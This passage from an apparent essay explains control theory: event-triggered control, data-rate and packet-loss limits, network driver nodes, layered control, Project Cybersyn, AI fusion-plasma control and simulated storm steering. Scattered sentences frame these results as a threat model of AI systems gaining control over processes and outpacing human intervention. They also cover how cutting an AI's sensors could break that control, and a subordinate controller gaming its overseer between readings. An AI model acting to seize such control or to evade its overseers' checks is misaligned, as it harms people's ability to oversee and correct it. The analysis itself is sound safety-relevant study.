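The formula for $T$ gives a safe schedule, but a controller on a fixed schedule often acts when nothing needs correcting. *Event-triggered control* acts only when the deviation crosses a limit. The Mississippi dams use both, with a daily schedule and a trigger for storms.

The control theorists Karl Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared the two methods on an integrator, a process that simply adds up the random kicks it receives. In the simplest version, each correction returns the process to zero at once. If we choose units in which the variance of the process grows by 1 per hour, the comparison goes as follows:

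- A timer resets the process every $h$ hours. The variance climbs from 0 to $h$ between resets, so it averages $h/2$.
- A trigger resets the process whenever it is a distance $D$ from zero. The average wait is $D^2$ hours, and the average squared deviation is $D^2/6$.
- For both methods to act equally often, $D^2$ must equal $h$. The trigger then leaves an average squared deviation of $h/6$, a third of what the timer leaves.

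The timer would have to act every 20 minutes to match a trigger that acts once an hour on average. It wastes some corrections when the process is near zero and makes others too late.

A controller that acts only when the process leaves its limits can act less often, but something must still monitor the process continuously. A cheap sensor with an alarm can do this. If the alarm is silent, however, either the process is within its limits or the alarm has failed, so a careful designer also has the sensor report at regular intervals.

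Event-triggered control also makes it harder to judge who controls a process. A controller that intervenes twice a year may look almost irrelevant, even if the process would have turned out differently had it not intervened. Counting an AI system's actions could therefore badly understate its control.

### Late and missing measurements

Delay lets deviations grow before the controller can respond to them. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.9 per step and every response comes five steps late, the system always carries the latest disturbance plus the five before it, which have already grown. In the worst case, these add up to about 51 times the size of one disturbance. A controller that responded before the next step would leave only the latest disturbance. Forecasting can't close this gap, because the extra disturbances arrive after the measurement on which the response is based.

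Delayed feedback can destabilise a process that would otherwise have stayed still. For example, a process that stays wherever the controller puts it might be sitting 1 unit above its target. At each step, the controller subtracts the whole deviation it measured one step earlier. The deviations run 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and then repeat forever, because the controller keeps correcting errors it has already removed. If it subtracts only half of the old deviation each time, the swings die out. A slow controller often has to make smaller corrections, so it also takes longer to deal with real disturbances.

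Some measurements never arrive. In 2004, Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues showed that there is a critical rate of loss, above which the expected squared error of even the best estimate grows without limit. If each measurement goes missing independently with probability $p$, the condition for a process with one growth factor is

$$p < \frac{1}{a^2}$$

Each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by $a^2$, where $a$ is the growth factor, and each measurement that arrives brings the error back down. If $p$ is the fraction of measurements lost, the average squared error grows without limit when $p a^2$ is greater than 1. With a growth factor of 1.9, the controller can therefore tolerate losing about 28% of its measurements. At a 30% loss rate, the chance of ten losses in a row is only about six in a million, but such a run multiplies the squared error by about 376,000. The error would look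 acceptable on most days, while a few long runs of losses would account for most of the average.

*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) combines this result with the data-rate theorem. Its condition covers messages that have limited size and sometimes fail to arrive. A process with a growth factor of 1.9 can be stabilized with two-bit messages if fewer than about 23% are lost, but with one-bit messages the limit is less than 4%. A high average data rate is therefore not enough. Two-bit messages with 30% losses deliver an average of 1.4 bits per step, well above the minimum of 0.93, yet the expected squared error still grows without limit.

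Connection failures harm control much more when they come in clusters. Under the condition Minero and colleagues derived, if the connection fails for five steps at a time, the controller can tolerate failures in only about 0.16% of five-step blocks, however much data it receives in the others. Cutting an AI system's sensors for one long stretch would therefore be a better way to break its control of a fast process than causing the same number of scattered failures.

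### Which processes permit rare correction

The table applies these results to four growth factors. The waiting times assume that the tolerated deviation is 10,000 times the measurement error and that no kicks arrive in between. The last column assumes independent losses and messages of unlimited size.

| Growth per step | Minimum bits per step | Longest wait (steps) | Tolerable losses |
|---|---|---|---|
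| 1.01 | 0.014 | 926 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 97 | 83% |
| 1.9 | 0.93 | 14 | 28% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4 | 1% |

Infrequent correction works for processes that are stable, that drift without amplifying their errors, or that diverge slowly. It fails for processes that diverge quickly, and for slower ones with large disturbances or long delays. What counts as quick depends on how often the controller acts. If a process's deviations double every hour, a program that acts every second sees almost no change between actions, but a committee that meets once a month cannot control it. An AI system could therefore have workable control of a process that no human institution can steer, because it acts more often. For the same reason, human intervention is a limited safeguard when a process diverges faster than people can react.

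All these figures are for linear processes, and real ones are roughly linear only near a particular state. Nair and colleagues showed that the sum of logarithms still gives the minimum data rate for holding a smooth nonlinear process near a fixed point. For larger regions they define a more general quantity, which can be very different from that sum. Their example is a chaotic map that always stays between 0 and 1. Left alone, it produces one bit of new information per step, but a controller needs no information to keep it between 0 and 1. The data a controller needs depends on how demanding its target is, and a controller that only has to keep a chaotic process within wide limits may have almost nothing to do.

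The data-rate theorem also assumes that the controller can push as hard as it needs to. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.9 per step and the strongest possible push is 1 unit, then any deviation above about 1.1 units grows by more than the controller can remove. Even a controller with perfect knowledge can't bring the process back from there. Real levers always have some limit, so no controller can keep an unstable process under control after a large enough disturbance.

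Finally, the theorems treat the growth factors as fixed and the kicks as independent of what the controller does, but people react to the controller. Traders who notice a pattern in a central bank's interventions will trade on it, which changes the process the bank is trying to steer, and an opponent can save its pushes until the controller's sensors fail. When a process is made of people, a growth factor estimated last year may be wrong because the controller's own actions have changed it.

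## Acting on a few parts, and through other controllers

The limits on data and timing assume that a controller can push a process in every direction in which it diverges. But in a network with thousands of parts, a controller can usually act directly on only a few, called *driver nodes*. It has to move the rest through the links between parts, or through other controllers that already run parts of the process.

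### Finding the driver nodes

In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how few driver nodes are needed to control a network. They counted a network as controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. This is a demanding standard, because the controller must be able to set each node to its own chosen value.

A single driver node can be enough to control a chain. For example, a controller might set the first of four nodes in a row, with each later node copying the previous node's value at every step. To leave the nodes at 3, 7, 2 and 5, the controller feeds in 5, 2, 7 and 3, in that order. This works because each node holds the signal from a different moment. If the first node instead feeds the other three directly, all three copy the same value at the same time, so no signal can make them differ. The controller then also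 has to act on two of those three nodes.

Liu and colleagues proved a general rule for linear networks. Choose as many links as possible, such that no two of them start at the same node or end at the same node. This set is a *maximum matching*. Every node that no chosen link points to needs its own signal. With $N$ nodes and $|M|$ chosen links, the minimum number of driver nodes is

$$N_D = \max(N - |M|,\ 1)$$

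For example, a network of five nodes might have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E.

1. A→B and A→C start at the same node, so only one can be in the matching. Choose A→B.
2. B→D and C→D end at the same node. Choose C→D.
3. D→E conflicts with neither, so choose it too.
4. The three chosen links point to B, D and E. That leaves A and C as the driver nodes.

Choosing A→C and B→D in the first two steps would make A and B the drivers, so different choices can give different drivers, but always the same number of them. The controller needs a second driver because B and C receive identical signals from A. With an extra link B→C, the matching could follow the chain A→B→C→D→E, and A alone would be enough.

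The method needs only a map of the links, not their strengths, and its answer holds for almost every combination of strengths. This property is called *structural controllability*. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) stresses that matching also avoids searching through every combination of nodes, about $10^{90}$ for a network of 300 nodes.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

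| Network | Nodes | Driver nodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| Contacts within a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% (one person) |

The researchers had expected social networks to need many drivers. Several needed very few, but a trust network from the review site Epinions needed drivers at 55% of its nodes. The number of drivers needed depends mostly on how many links each node has. Dense networks with evenly spread links need few. The manufacturing company's network was dense, with 2,228 links among 77 people. Driver nodes tend not to be the best-connected ones, because a hub sends the same signal to all its neighbours.

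The calculation treats people as nodes that pass on signals in fixed proportions and never refuse, so it does not show that someone who controlled one employee could run the manufacturing company.

### What the count leaves out

The method implied that a controller would have to act on about 80% of the genes in a regulatory network. But Müller and Schuppert (2011) pointed out in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* that experimenters had turned one type of cell into another by acting on five or fewer of about 30,000 genes. Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming only moves a cell between stable states it already has, whereas their figure is for reaching any state. They added that the maps of gene regulation were very incomplete, and that ten times as many links would lower the figure to about 11%.

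The reply preserves the theorem but makes the driver count less relevant to most controllers, which rarely need to reach every state. A controller that only needs to reach one of a network's natural states may need far fewer drivers, much as a small correction can select an existing pattern in a chaotic process.

Another criticism concerns what each node does by itself. In the star-shaped example, the outer nodes discard their old values and copy the new one. Real nodes often retain something, as a warehouse keeps stock or a room keeps heat. *AI Pontryagin or how artificial neural networks learn to control dynamical systems* (Böttcher, Antulov-Fantulin and Asikis, 2022) cites later work by Cowan and colleagues, who found that a single varying input is enough for structural controllability when nodes have dynamics of their own.

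A small calculation shows why. Let A feed both B and C, which start at zero. At each step, B keeps half of its old value, C keeps a tenth, and both add whatever A sends. To bring B to 1 and C to 0, A sends 2.5 and then −0.25:

$$B = 0.5 \times 2.5 - 0.25 = 1, \qquad C = 0.1 \times 2.5 - 0.25 = 0$$

Because the effects of past inputs fade at different rates in B and C, one signal can separate them. Liu and colleagues accept that such self-links lower the number of drivers in gene networks. But that signal may still have to enter the network at many points. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) describes a case in which one signal controls the whole network but feeds directly into every node. So even when the driver count is low, a controller may have to act on most of the network.

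### How hard the controller must push

If B keeps 50% of its old value and C keeps 49%, the network is still controllable in principle, but A now has to send 100 and then −49 to get the same result. Effort is usually measured by *control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs over time, which here rises from about 6 to about 12,400. If B and C keep exactly the same share, no amount of energy is enough. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that in human networks the energy can represent the burden of changing people's behaviour, such as the economic and social harm from distancing rules in an epidemic.

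*Controlling complex networks* (2012) drew attention to this gap between what is possible in principle and what a controller can do in practice. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) found that even networks with similar structures differ enormously in the energy needed to control them, and that some need so much that control is practically impossible. A controller that acts on only the minimum set of driver nodes can therefore need far more energy than it has.

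Distance is a large part of the reason. If every link in a chain passes on half of what it receives, moving a node ten links away by one unit takes an input of 1,024 and an energy of about a million. A second driver halfway along needs an input of only 32 and an energy of about a thousand. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports that, in general, the expected energy falls exponentially as the number of drivers grows and rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final state the controller prescribes. According to *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018), the few targets furthest from any driver account for most of the energy.

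A controller can therefore use much less energy by adding a few drivers, placing them well or leaving the most remote nodes uncontrolled. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) found that well-placed drivers could require orders of magnitude less energy than randomly placed ones. In an example in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (2019), controlling 90% of the nodes took much less energy than controlling them all, provided the controller had enough time. Full control of a large network would probably take more energy than an AI system with access to a few parts could supply, but the system might not need full control to achieve its goals.

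### Learning the control signal

The matching method identifies where to push but doesn't provide the signal. For a linear network with known link strengths, a formula gives the signal that uses the least energy. Most other networks have no such formula, and conventional numerical methods can be slow. Böttcher and colleagues trained neural networks to find the signal instead. They named their method AI Pontryagin, after the mathematician whose maximum principle underlies much of the theory of least-cost control. It works as follows:

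1. A small neural network takes the time as its input and produces a control signal.
2. A program simulates the process under that signal until a deadline.
3. The program measures how far the final state is from the target.
4. It calculates how each of the neural network's weights contributed to the error, changes them all slightly, and runs the simulation again.

This procedure doesn't penalise energy use, but the learned signal tends to use little energy anyway, because training starts from a weak signal and strengthens it only as much as is needed to reduce the error. On a linear process with two variables, the learned signal almost exactly matched the known optimum after 30,000 rounds of training.

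The harder tests used Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of coupled rhythms in which each oscillator has its own frequency but is pulled towards its neighbours. Böttcher and colleagues set the coupling at a tenth of the strength needed for the oscillators to synchronise unaided. AI Pontryagin synchronised 225 oscillators on four kinds of network. On a grid of 2,500, it synchronised them as well as a conventional method did, using about 0.5% more energy but taking 1 second on average instead of 74. It also steered 1,024 oscillators into two groups with different phases.

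The speed is more impressive than the energy figures for the oscillators, because the researchers tuned the training so that both methods would give similar results. In the comparisons with the conventional method, a single signal changed the coupling of every oscillator, so these tests don't show control through a few driver nodes. A supplement does report good synchronisation when the controller acts on only a fraction of the oscillators. The method also needs the equations of the process. The neural network's only input is the time, so it produces an open-loop plan, which can't correct for a disturbance that the simulation left out.

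Later work has addressed some of these limits. The same researchers studied feedback versions in a companion paper, and *Pontryagin Optimal Control via Neural Networks* (2022) presents a related method that learns both how an unknown process behaves and how to control it. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) lists work on inventories with two suppliers and on "digital twins", or computer models of patients. The AI Pontryagin paper leaves blackouts to future research, although Frankfurt School, where Böttcher works, mentioned them in its announcement of the method.

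### Setting targets for faster controllers

A controller that can't compute or deliver every input may be able to leave the fast adjustments to another controller. In *layered control*, an outer controller sets targets and an inner controller acts more quickly to reach them. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a common version, in which a slow planner sits above a simple feedback loop.

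In a greenhouse, for example, an outer controller has to keep the plants at 20°C but can only change the setting of a thermostat. In each ten-minute step, the thermostat closes half the gap between the temperature at its sensor and the setting. The sensor hangs near the heater, where the air is 4°C warmer than around the plants, so a setting of 20°C leaves the plants at 16°C. The outer controller reads a thermometer among the plants and changes the setting by the full difference between that reading and 20°C. Each change takes effect one step later. The table shows the temperature of the plants when the outer controller acts once every ten steps and when it acts at every step.

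| Step | Acts every ten steps (°C) | Acts every step (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 24.3 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| 7 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 16.4 |

The patient controller raises the setting to 24°C once and waits. The hasty one overcorrects, as controllers with delayed feedback tend to, and has raised the setting to 30°C by the third step. The temperature then swings between about 15.7°C and 24.3°C forever, although each controller would work well without the other. Correcting an eighth of the error each time would stop the swings but leave the plants about 1°C too cold after ten steps.

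The thermostat's target also differs slightly from the outer controller's, because the thermostat regulates the air temperature at its own sensor. The outer controller can correct this difference only because it has a separate thermometer. If it relied on the thermostat's sensor, it would get a reading of 20°C and leave the plants at 16°C indefinitely.

A steady bias is otherwise fairly harmless. If the thermostat saved fuel by delivering only three quarters of every increase, successive corrections would shrink the error from 4°C to 1°C and then to 0.25°C. It would be much worse if the thermostat let the greenhouse cool between the outer controller's readings and warmed it again just before the next one. An AI system managing other agents in a firm could face the same problem, and so could people managing the AI system.

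Engineers can guarantee some results by designing both layers together. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) gives the planner its own set of limits, chosen jointly with an inner controller whose tracking error has a known bound. For example, if the plants must stay below 25°C and the thermostat can miss its target by 1°C, the planner should never aim above 24°C. The guarantee covers the output limits only at the planner's time steps, so the output could still violate them in between.

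### Correction by exception in Chile

In *correction by exception*, lower controllers handle everything within a normal range and pass up only the problems they fail to fix. Chile tried to run its nationalised industries this way between 1971 and 1973, under the socialist president Salvador Allende. Fernando Flores, a senior official at the state development agency CORFO, recruited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design the system, called Project Cybersyn. Beer drew on Ashby's law of requisite variety and on the human nervous system, which regulates most of the body without conscious attention.

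In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, the historian Eden Medina (2006) describes how engineers visited factories and picked about five critical indicators for each to report, such as raw materials used, energy needed or the share of workers absent. They took absenteeism as a measure of "social unease". Enterprises sent their figures to Santiago by telex, a network of connected teleprinters. Beer promised real-time control in his early reports, but each enterprise could send data only once a day, and a single mainframe computer processed all of it.

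The software, Cyberstride, discarded figures within an indicator's acceptable range and compared new figures with its forecasts. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* explains that the software used Bayesian statistics to judge whether a surprising figure marked a lasting jump, the start of a linear or exponential trend, or a passing blip. The resulting signal contained little detail. According to an online notebook, also titled *Project Cybersyn*, the writer Dan Davies summed up the possible messages as roughly "all normal" and "something is wrong at the mill".

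An alert was supposed to go first only to the enterprise's government-appointed manager. If that manager didn't fix the problem within a set time, the alert would go to the committee for the whole sector, such as textiles. Next it would go to CORFO's general management, who could meet in a purpose-built operations room to move resources between industries. CORFO's most senior managers would step in only if all of this failed.

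The time allowed at each level determined how much independence the level below had, and Beer called the choice of these times "designing freedom". In an invented example, a hundred enterprises with five indicators each produce 500 figures a day. If 1% of them fall outside the range by chance, managers receive five false alerts a day. If half of the open alerts clear up each day, about 17 a week reach the committees under a one-day limit, but only about four under a three-day limit. However, a real fault that doubled every day would be eight times as large by the time a committee heard of it after three days.

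Little of this operated as designed. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, and by May 1973 the system was due to cover more than 100 enterprises, about 27% of the nationalised sector. Yet Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent each day's results straight to CORFO without alerting the enterprises' managers first, which removed the step meant to protect their independence. The operations room reached only the prototype stage, the economic simulator stayed experimental, and most workers never knew the system existed. One engineer who modelled textile factories wrote that he hadn't seen a single manager motivated by its central idea.

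The government regularly used only the telex network. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials sent about 2,000 messages a day over it to find open roads and direct fuel and materials to where they were most needed. One CORFO official credited it with coordinating 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The government survived, but it also brought three military officers into the cabinet to end the strike, so it's hard to say how much the network contributed. After the strike, CORFO compiled a daily report on production from data a few days old. Economic statistics had previously taken six months.

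Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence about correction by exception, which Chile barely tried, and better evidence for the value of fast reporting. It also monitored only part of the process the government needed to steer. Production figures didn't cover inflation, foreign credit or hoarding, and better figures wouldn't have given the government a way to fix those problems. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could still use the telex network to locate trucks and open roads, but they couldn't stop opponents from attacking the trucks. The military overthrew Allende the following month.

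## Weather and fusion plasma

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that it is electrically charged, and heats it until atomic nuclei fuse. Operators cannot direct the individual particles, so they adjust magnets, heating beams and gas valves, and the plasma rearranges itself in response. Chile's factories reported once a day, but the plasma in a fusion experiment can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second, so a tokamak's controller has to measure and act much faster than the people who choose its targets.

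### A fast loop around an unstable plasma

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and EPFL, a Swiss university, reported an early success in controlling fusion plasma with AI. They trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then let it set the voltages of the magnetic coils in EPFL's tokamak. The network held the plasma in several shapes they had specified.

Researchers at Princeton worked on a different problem, the *tearing mode*. In this instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, which lets heat escape and can end the fusion reaction. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* describes a controller that adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of the particle beams to keep the estimated likelihood of tearing below a threshold. The model that estimated this likelihood could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds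 ahead, according to Nuclear News' *AI can predict and prevent fusion plasma instabilities in milliseconds* (2024).

The Princeton group's newer system, PACMAN, runs many such models in one loop. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe its tests on a tokamak in San Diego, and the journal *Nuclear Fusion* published their paper in July 2026. Each cycle has four stages:

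1. The software collects the latest temperatures, densities and magnetic signals and checks them for errors.
2. Machine-learning models estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do.
3. Controllers turn those estimates into requests, such as more beam power.
4. The software checks for conflicting requests, cuts each one to fit limits that people have set, and passes it to the lower-level programs that run the hardware.

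Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reported in September that a PACMAN cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, which is about 50 cycles per second. In SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, Rothstein estimates that a focused human operator takes on the order of seconds to respond.

To prevent tearing modes, PACMAN aims the tokamak's gyrotrons, six devices that heat the plasma with microwave beams. The beams normally drive an electric current in a region away from the plasma's centre. If the estimated probability of tearing rises above 10%, the first gyrotron switches to the layer where the tear would form. Above 20%, a second switches too, and so on. The software smooths the probability first, so that one bad reading doesn't redirect a beam.

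The forecast takes 0.6 milliseconds to compute, but turning a gyrotron's mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so faster computing would help very little. A conventional controller detects a tearing mode only after it has started, and the mode would keep growing while the mirror turned. In one experiment, the model predicted the mode about 200 milliseconds ahead, which left enough time to move the mirror and prevent the mode.

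Another experiment controlled the density and rotation of the plasma at 33 points between its centre and its edge. A neural network compressed the measurements into about ten numbers, chosen so that the plasma's behaviour was roughly linear in them. A conventional optimiser then calculated the beam power, torque, microwave power and gas flow that would bring those numbers closest to their targets. The compression took 4 milliseconds and the optimisation up to 10, which fits within a 20-millisecond cycle. Physicists' detailed simulations can take days or months, so this kind of control requires a learned approximation.

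PACMAN handles faults crudely. If an essential measurement is missing, the affected controller does nothing. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, the software sends neither and alerts the operators. Rothstein and colleagues chose these rules to protect the machine. But an unstable plasma keeps diverging while the controller does nothing, and they acknowledge that inaction is sometimes more dangerous than a bad action.

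The system is also too slow for vertical displacement events, in which the whole plasma moves up or down within about a millisecond, so faster controllers have to handle those. PACMAN is therefore an outer layer that depends on inner control loops it doesn't run.

These tests were run on a real machine, so they are much stronger evidence than any of the weather experiments. But the paper mostly describes experiments that worked and doesn't report how often the controllers failed over repeated runs. Physicists also examined each run and adjusted the controllers before the next one. A power plant would have to keep its plasma stable for far longer, with fewer chances to stop and retune.

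### Control without seeing the true state

Unlike the plasma in a fusion reactor, a storm has no surrounding magnets to control it, and satellites and weather stations measure it only in part. The weather experiments described here were all computer simulations. In Project Stormfury, between 1962 and 1981, the United States tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, but the researchers could not confirm a robust effect.

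Simulations can make storms look easier to control than they are. Most earlier studies simulated a storm without any intervention, treated that run as the truth, and compared it with a second run that included the intervention. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that this method assumes unlimited predictability. A researcher can find a tiny push that works because they already know how the simulated storm will develop, but a forecaster could not do this for a real storm.

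In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, proposed a stricter test, which they called a *control simulation experiment*:

1. One simulation, the "nature run", stands in for the real atmosphere. The controller never sees its true state.
2. The controller receives noisy observations of the nature run and combines them with its own forecast to estimate the current state.
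3. It makes several forecasts from slightly different versions of that estimate.
4. If a forecast leads to an unwanted outcome, the controller calculates a small push and applies it to the nature run.
5. New observations arrive, and the cycle repeats.

Miyoshi and Sun tried this on Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of a fluid heated from below. It has three variables, one for the rate of convection and two for differences in temperature:

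$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Plotted in three dimensions, the state traces loops on two wings, like a butterfly's, and switches between them at irregular times. The goal was to keep it on one wing.

Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* describes a controller that received an observation at every eighth time step and made three forecasts. If any forecast switched wings, the controller applied the same small push at each step until the next observation. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 experiments of 1,000 cycles for each combination of push size and forecast length. When the forecasts reached far enough ahead, the controller kept the state on its wing at least 80% of the time. Pushes that were too large or too small did worse.

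The result shows that a controller can control a chaotic process using only estimates, but the conditions were favorable. Small errors in this model grow by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time on average. With the usual time step of 0.01 units, they grow by only about 7% between observations. The controller could also directly push the state of the whole process, which no device can do to the atmosphere. Miyoshi and Sun warned that an extreme event might happen without any change of wing, so even perfect control of the model's wings might not prevent one.

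### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a much more realistic process. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in a conventional weather model covering a square of ocean 2,000 km on each side, with grid points 5 km apart. They made 101 versions with slightly different initial water vapour, picked one at random as the nature run, and gave the controller the other 100 as its ensemble of forecasts.

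The controller's target was a central pressure of 960 hectopascals (hPa), up from about 955. A higher central pressure means a weaker storm. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller estimated the storm's state, forecast one hour ahead, and removed some water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre.

To choose where to remove it, the researchers adapted a standard method for correcting forecasts with measurements. They entered the target as though it were an observation made an hour in the future. For a single location, the change in water vapour $q$ is then

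$$\Delta q = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(q,p)}{\operatorname{var}(p)+R}\,(p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{forecast}})$$

Here $p$ is the central pressure an hour later, and the covariance and variance are calculated across the 100 forecasts. A larger $R$ makes the controller's adjustments smaller. Suppose forecasts with drier air at some location tend to end with higher pressure, giving a covariance of −0.1. If the variance and $R$ are both 1 and the forecast pressure is 955 hPa, the formula gives −0.05 × 5 = −0.25, so the controller removes 0.25 grams of vapour per kilogram of air. The method requires no theory of cyclones, because the ensemble shows which changes tend to precede a weaker storm.

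Without restrictions, the method would alter almost every point near the storm. The researchers therefore discarded pushes that were weak relative to the uncertainty at each point, trying six thresholds from 0 to 0.95 of the strongest push. The five lower thresholds weakened the cyclone, although the stricter ones took longer than a day to have a clear effect. The strictest, 0.95, did not weaken it. The controller concentrated on air about 250 km from the centre, upstream of the most active thunderstorms. Drying that air reduced the heat released in the ring of cloud around the eye.

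According to Sawada and colleagues, each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres if its location keeps changing with the storm. They compare this with the roughly 100,000 square kilometres needed in an earlier study of cooling the ocean surface. The area is smaller largely because the controller uses feedback, moving the intervention each hour to where it is likely to be most effective, based on the latest forecasts. The controller steers the storm over three days but never needs to forecast it more than an hour ahead.

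Sawada and colleagues tested the method on one nature run and did not assess how often it would succeed on others. The controller's forecasts came from the same weather model as the nature run, so they contained no model error. The simulated observations were also much denser than those of a real cyclone, with wind, temperature and humidity measured hourly at every second grid point. The researchers present the work as a way to search for interventions and say that it doesn't demonstrate that cyclones are controllable.

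### Moving Hurricane Sandy in an AI model

A controller could try to change a storm's path instead of weakening it. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) proposes nudging the large-scale winds that carry storms, at places and times where the atmosphere will amplify the nudge. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang and three colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into New Jersey in October 2012 and killed 233 people.

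The team used Aurora, an AI forecasting model trained on records of past weather. Such models need little computing time, so researchers can test many interventions on the same storm. Starting a week before the end of the simulation, the team calculated where neighbouring parcels of air would separate fastest over the next 48 hours. This rate of separation is a short-term, local version of the Lyapunov exponent. They chose three sites in and around the Caribbean where small separations would grow roughly 19 to 26 times in those two days. At each site they altered the temperature and humidity within 300 km, as if cloud seeding had turned 60% of the water vapour to ice, then ran Aurora.

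After seven days, the storm was 361 km from where it would otherwise have been. Five trials with the same seeding at randomly chosen sites shifted the storm by 30 to 135 km, with an average of 98 km. The largest of these shifts came from a trial in which one random site was very close to one of the three selected sites.

Most of the 361 km gap between the two storms opened in the last two days. For the first five days, the altered storm stayed within about 50 km of the original. When both versions reached the region where Sandy turned, they were about 36 km apart, which was enough for an approaching trough of low pressure to carry one towards New Jersey and leave the other to head out to sea.

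Choosing the site clearly mattered in this simulation, but five random trials on one storm can't show how reliable the method is. Variants of the method did no better than chance. When the team chose sites using winds from a lower altitude, the shift was only 55 km. The team had a physical reason to prefer winds from the higher altitude, which do more to steer a cyclone, but other storms would be a fairer test.

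The team got even larger shifts from the Pacific. They warmed the air at 25 sites, one at a time. The three best sites were along 165°W, and warming them together moved Sandy by 508 km. But the team identified these sites only after seeing the results for the same storm. Their two methods for picking Pacific sites in advance moved it by 100 and 136 km, while a site picked at random from the 25 would have moved it by 168 km on average. The 508 km shift therefore shows how sensitive the simulated storm was, but not that a controller could have known which sites to warm.

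Aurora adds uncertainty because it doesn't enforce physical laws such as conservation of energy. Sandy also falls within the period covered by Aurora's training data. The seeding heated some of the air by 21°C, and a model trained on ordinary weather may be inaccurate for a change that large.

The Sandy experiment shows influence rather than control. The team applied one open-loop push, with no chosen destination and no later correction.

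### What counts as a small push

These papers all describe small interventions, but they measure their size differently. Huang and colleagues report that controlling the 1963 Lorenz model took less than 0.03% of the system's total energy, and that controlling a related model of the jet stream took less than 2% for most of the simulation. The figures come from experiments like those in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026), where the controller acted only when the process became locally unstable. In the 1963 model, it intervened at 201 of 2,000 steps.

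The "energy" in those percentages is not physical energy. It is the squared size of the push divided by the sum of the squared variables:

$$\frac{u^2}{x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

An energy ratio makes a small push look much smaller because it squares the push's relative size. A ratio of 0.03% means the push is about 1.7% as large as the state, and a ratio of 2% means about 14%. Changing the jet stream by 14% would be an enormous undertaking.

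The intervention in the cyclone study covers a small area but requires a large change within it. Removing half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air, over 1,000 square kilometres and to a height of 500 metres, means extracting roughly 300,000 tonnes of water. The controller would have to repeat this every hour in a different place. Sawada and colleagues equate it to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. They note that thin chemical films have cut evaporation by up to 50% under idealised conditions, but nobody knows how they would perform on a real ocean under a cyclone.

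The Sandy experiment used a much larger push. Its three discs cover about 850,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Texas. If most of that air was humid enough to seed, warming a layer with about a quarter of the mass of the atmosphere above the discs by an average of 17°C would take nearly $4 \times 10^{19}$ joules, or around 6% of the energy people use in a year. The heat would come from the water vapour rather than the aircraft, but the operator would have to make the vapour freeze, and existing cloud seeding can't do that on anything close to this scale.

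Huang's team tested weaker versions:

| Share of vapour frozen | Radius of each site (km) | Shift after seven days (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 361 |
| 30% | 300 | 121 |
| 10% | 300 | 9 |
| 60% | 100 | 18 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 |

The team calls 10% near-realistic because existing seeding programmes increase precipitation by 5–15%. But those programmes cover 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, while each 300 km disc covers about 280,000, so even the 9 km shift depends on seeding a far larger area than anyone does now. The steep drop also suggests a threshold, where a push that leaves the storm on the same side of the fork achieves almost nothing, however well the controller chooses its location.

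Several weaker interventions might together be enough. The team suggests repeating the seeding at new sites over the first three days, but hasn't tested this.

### Acting early or acting hard

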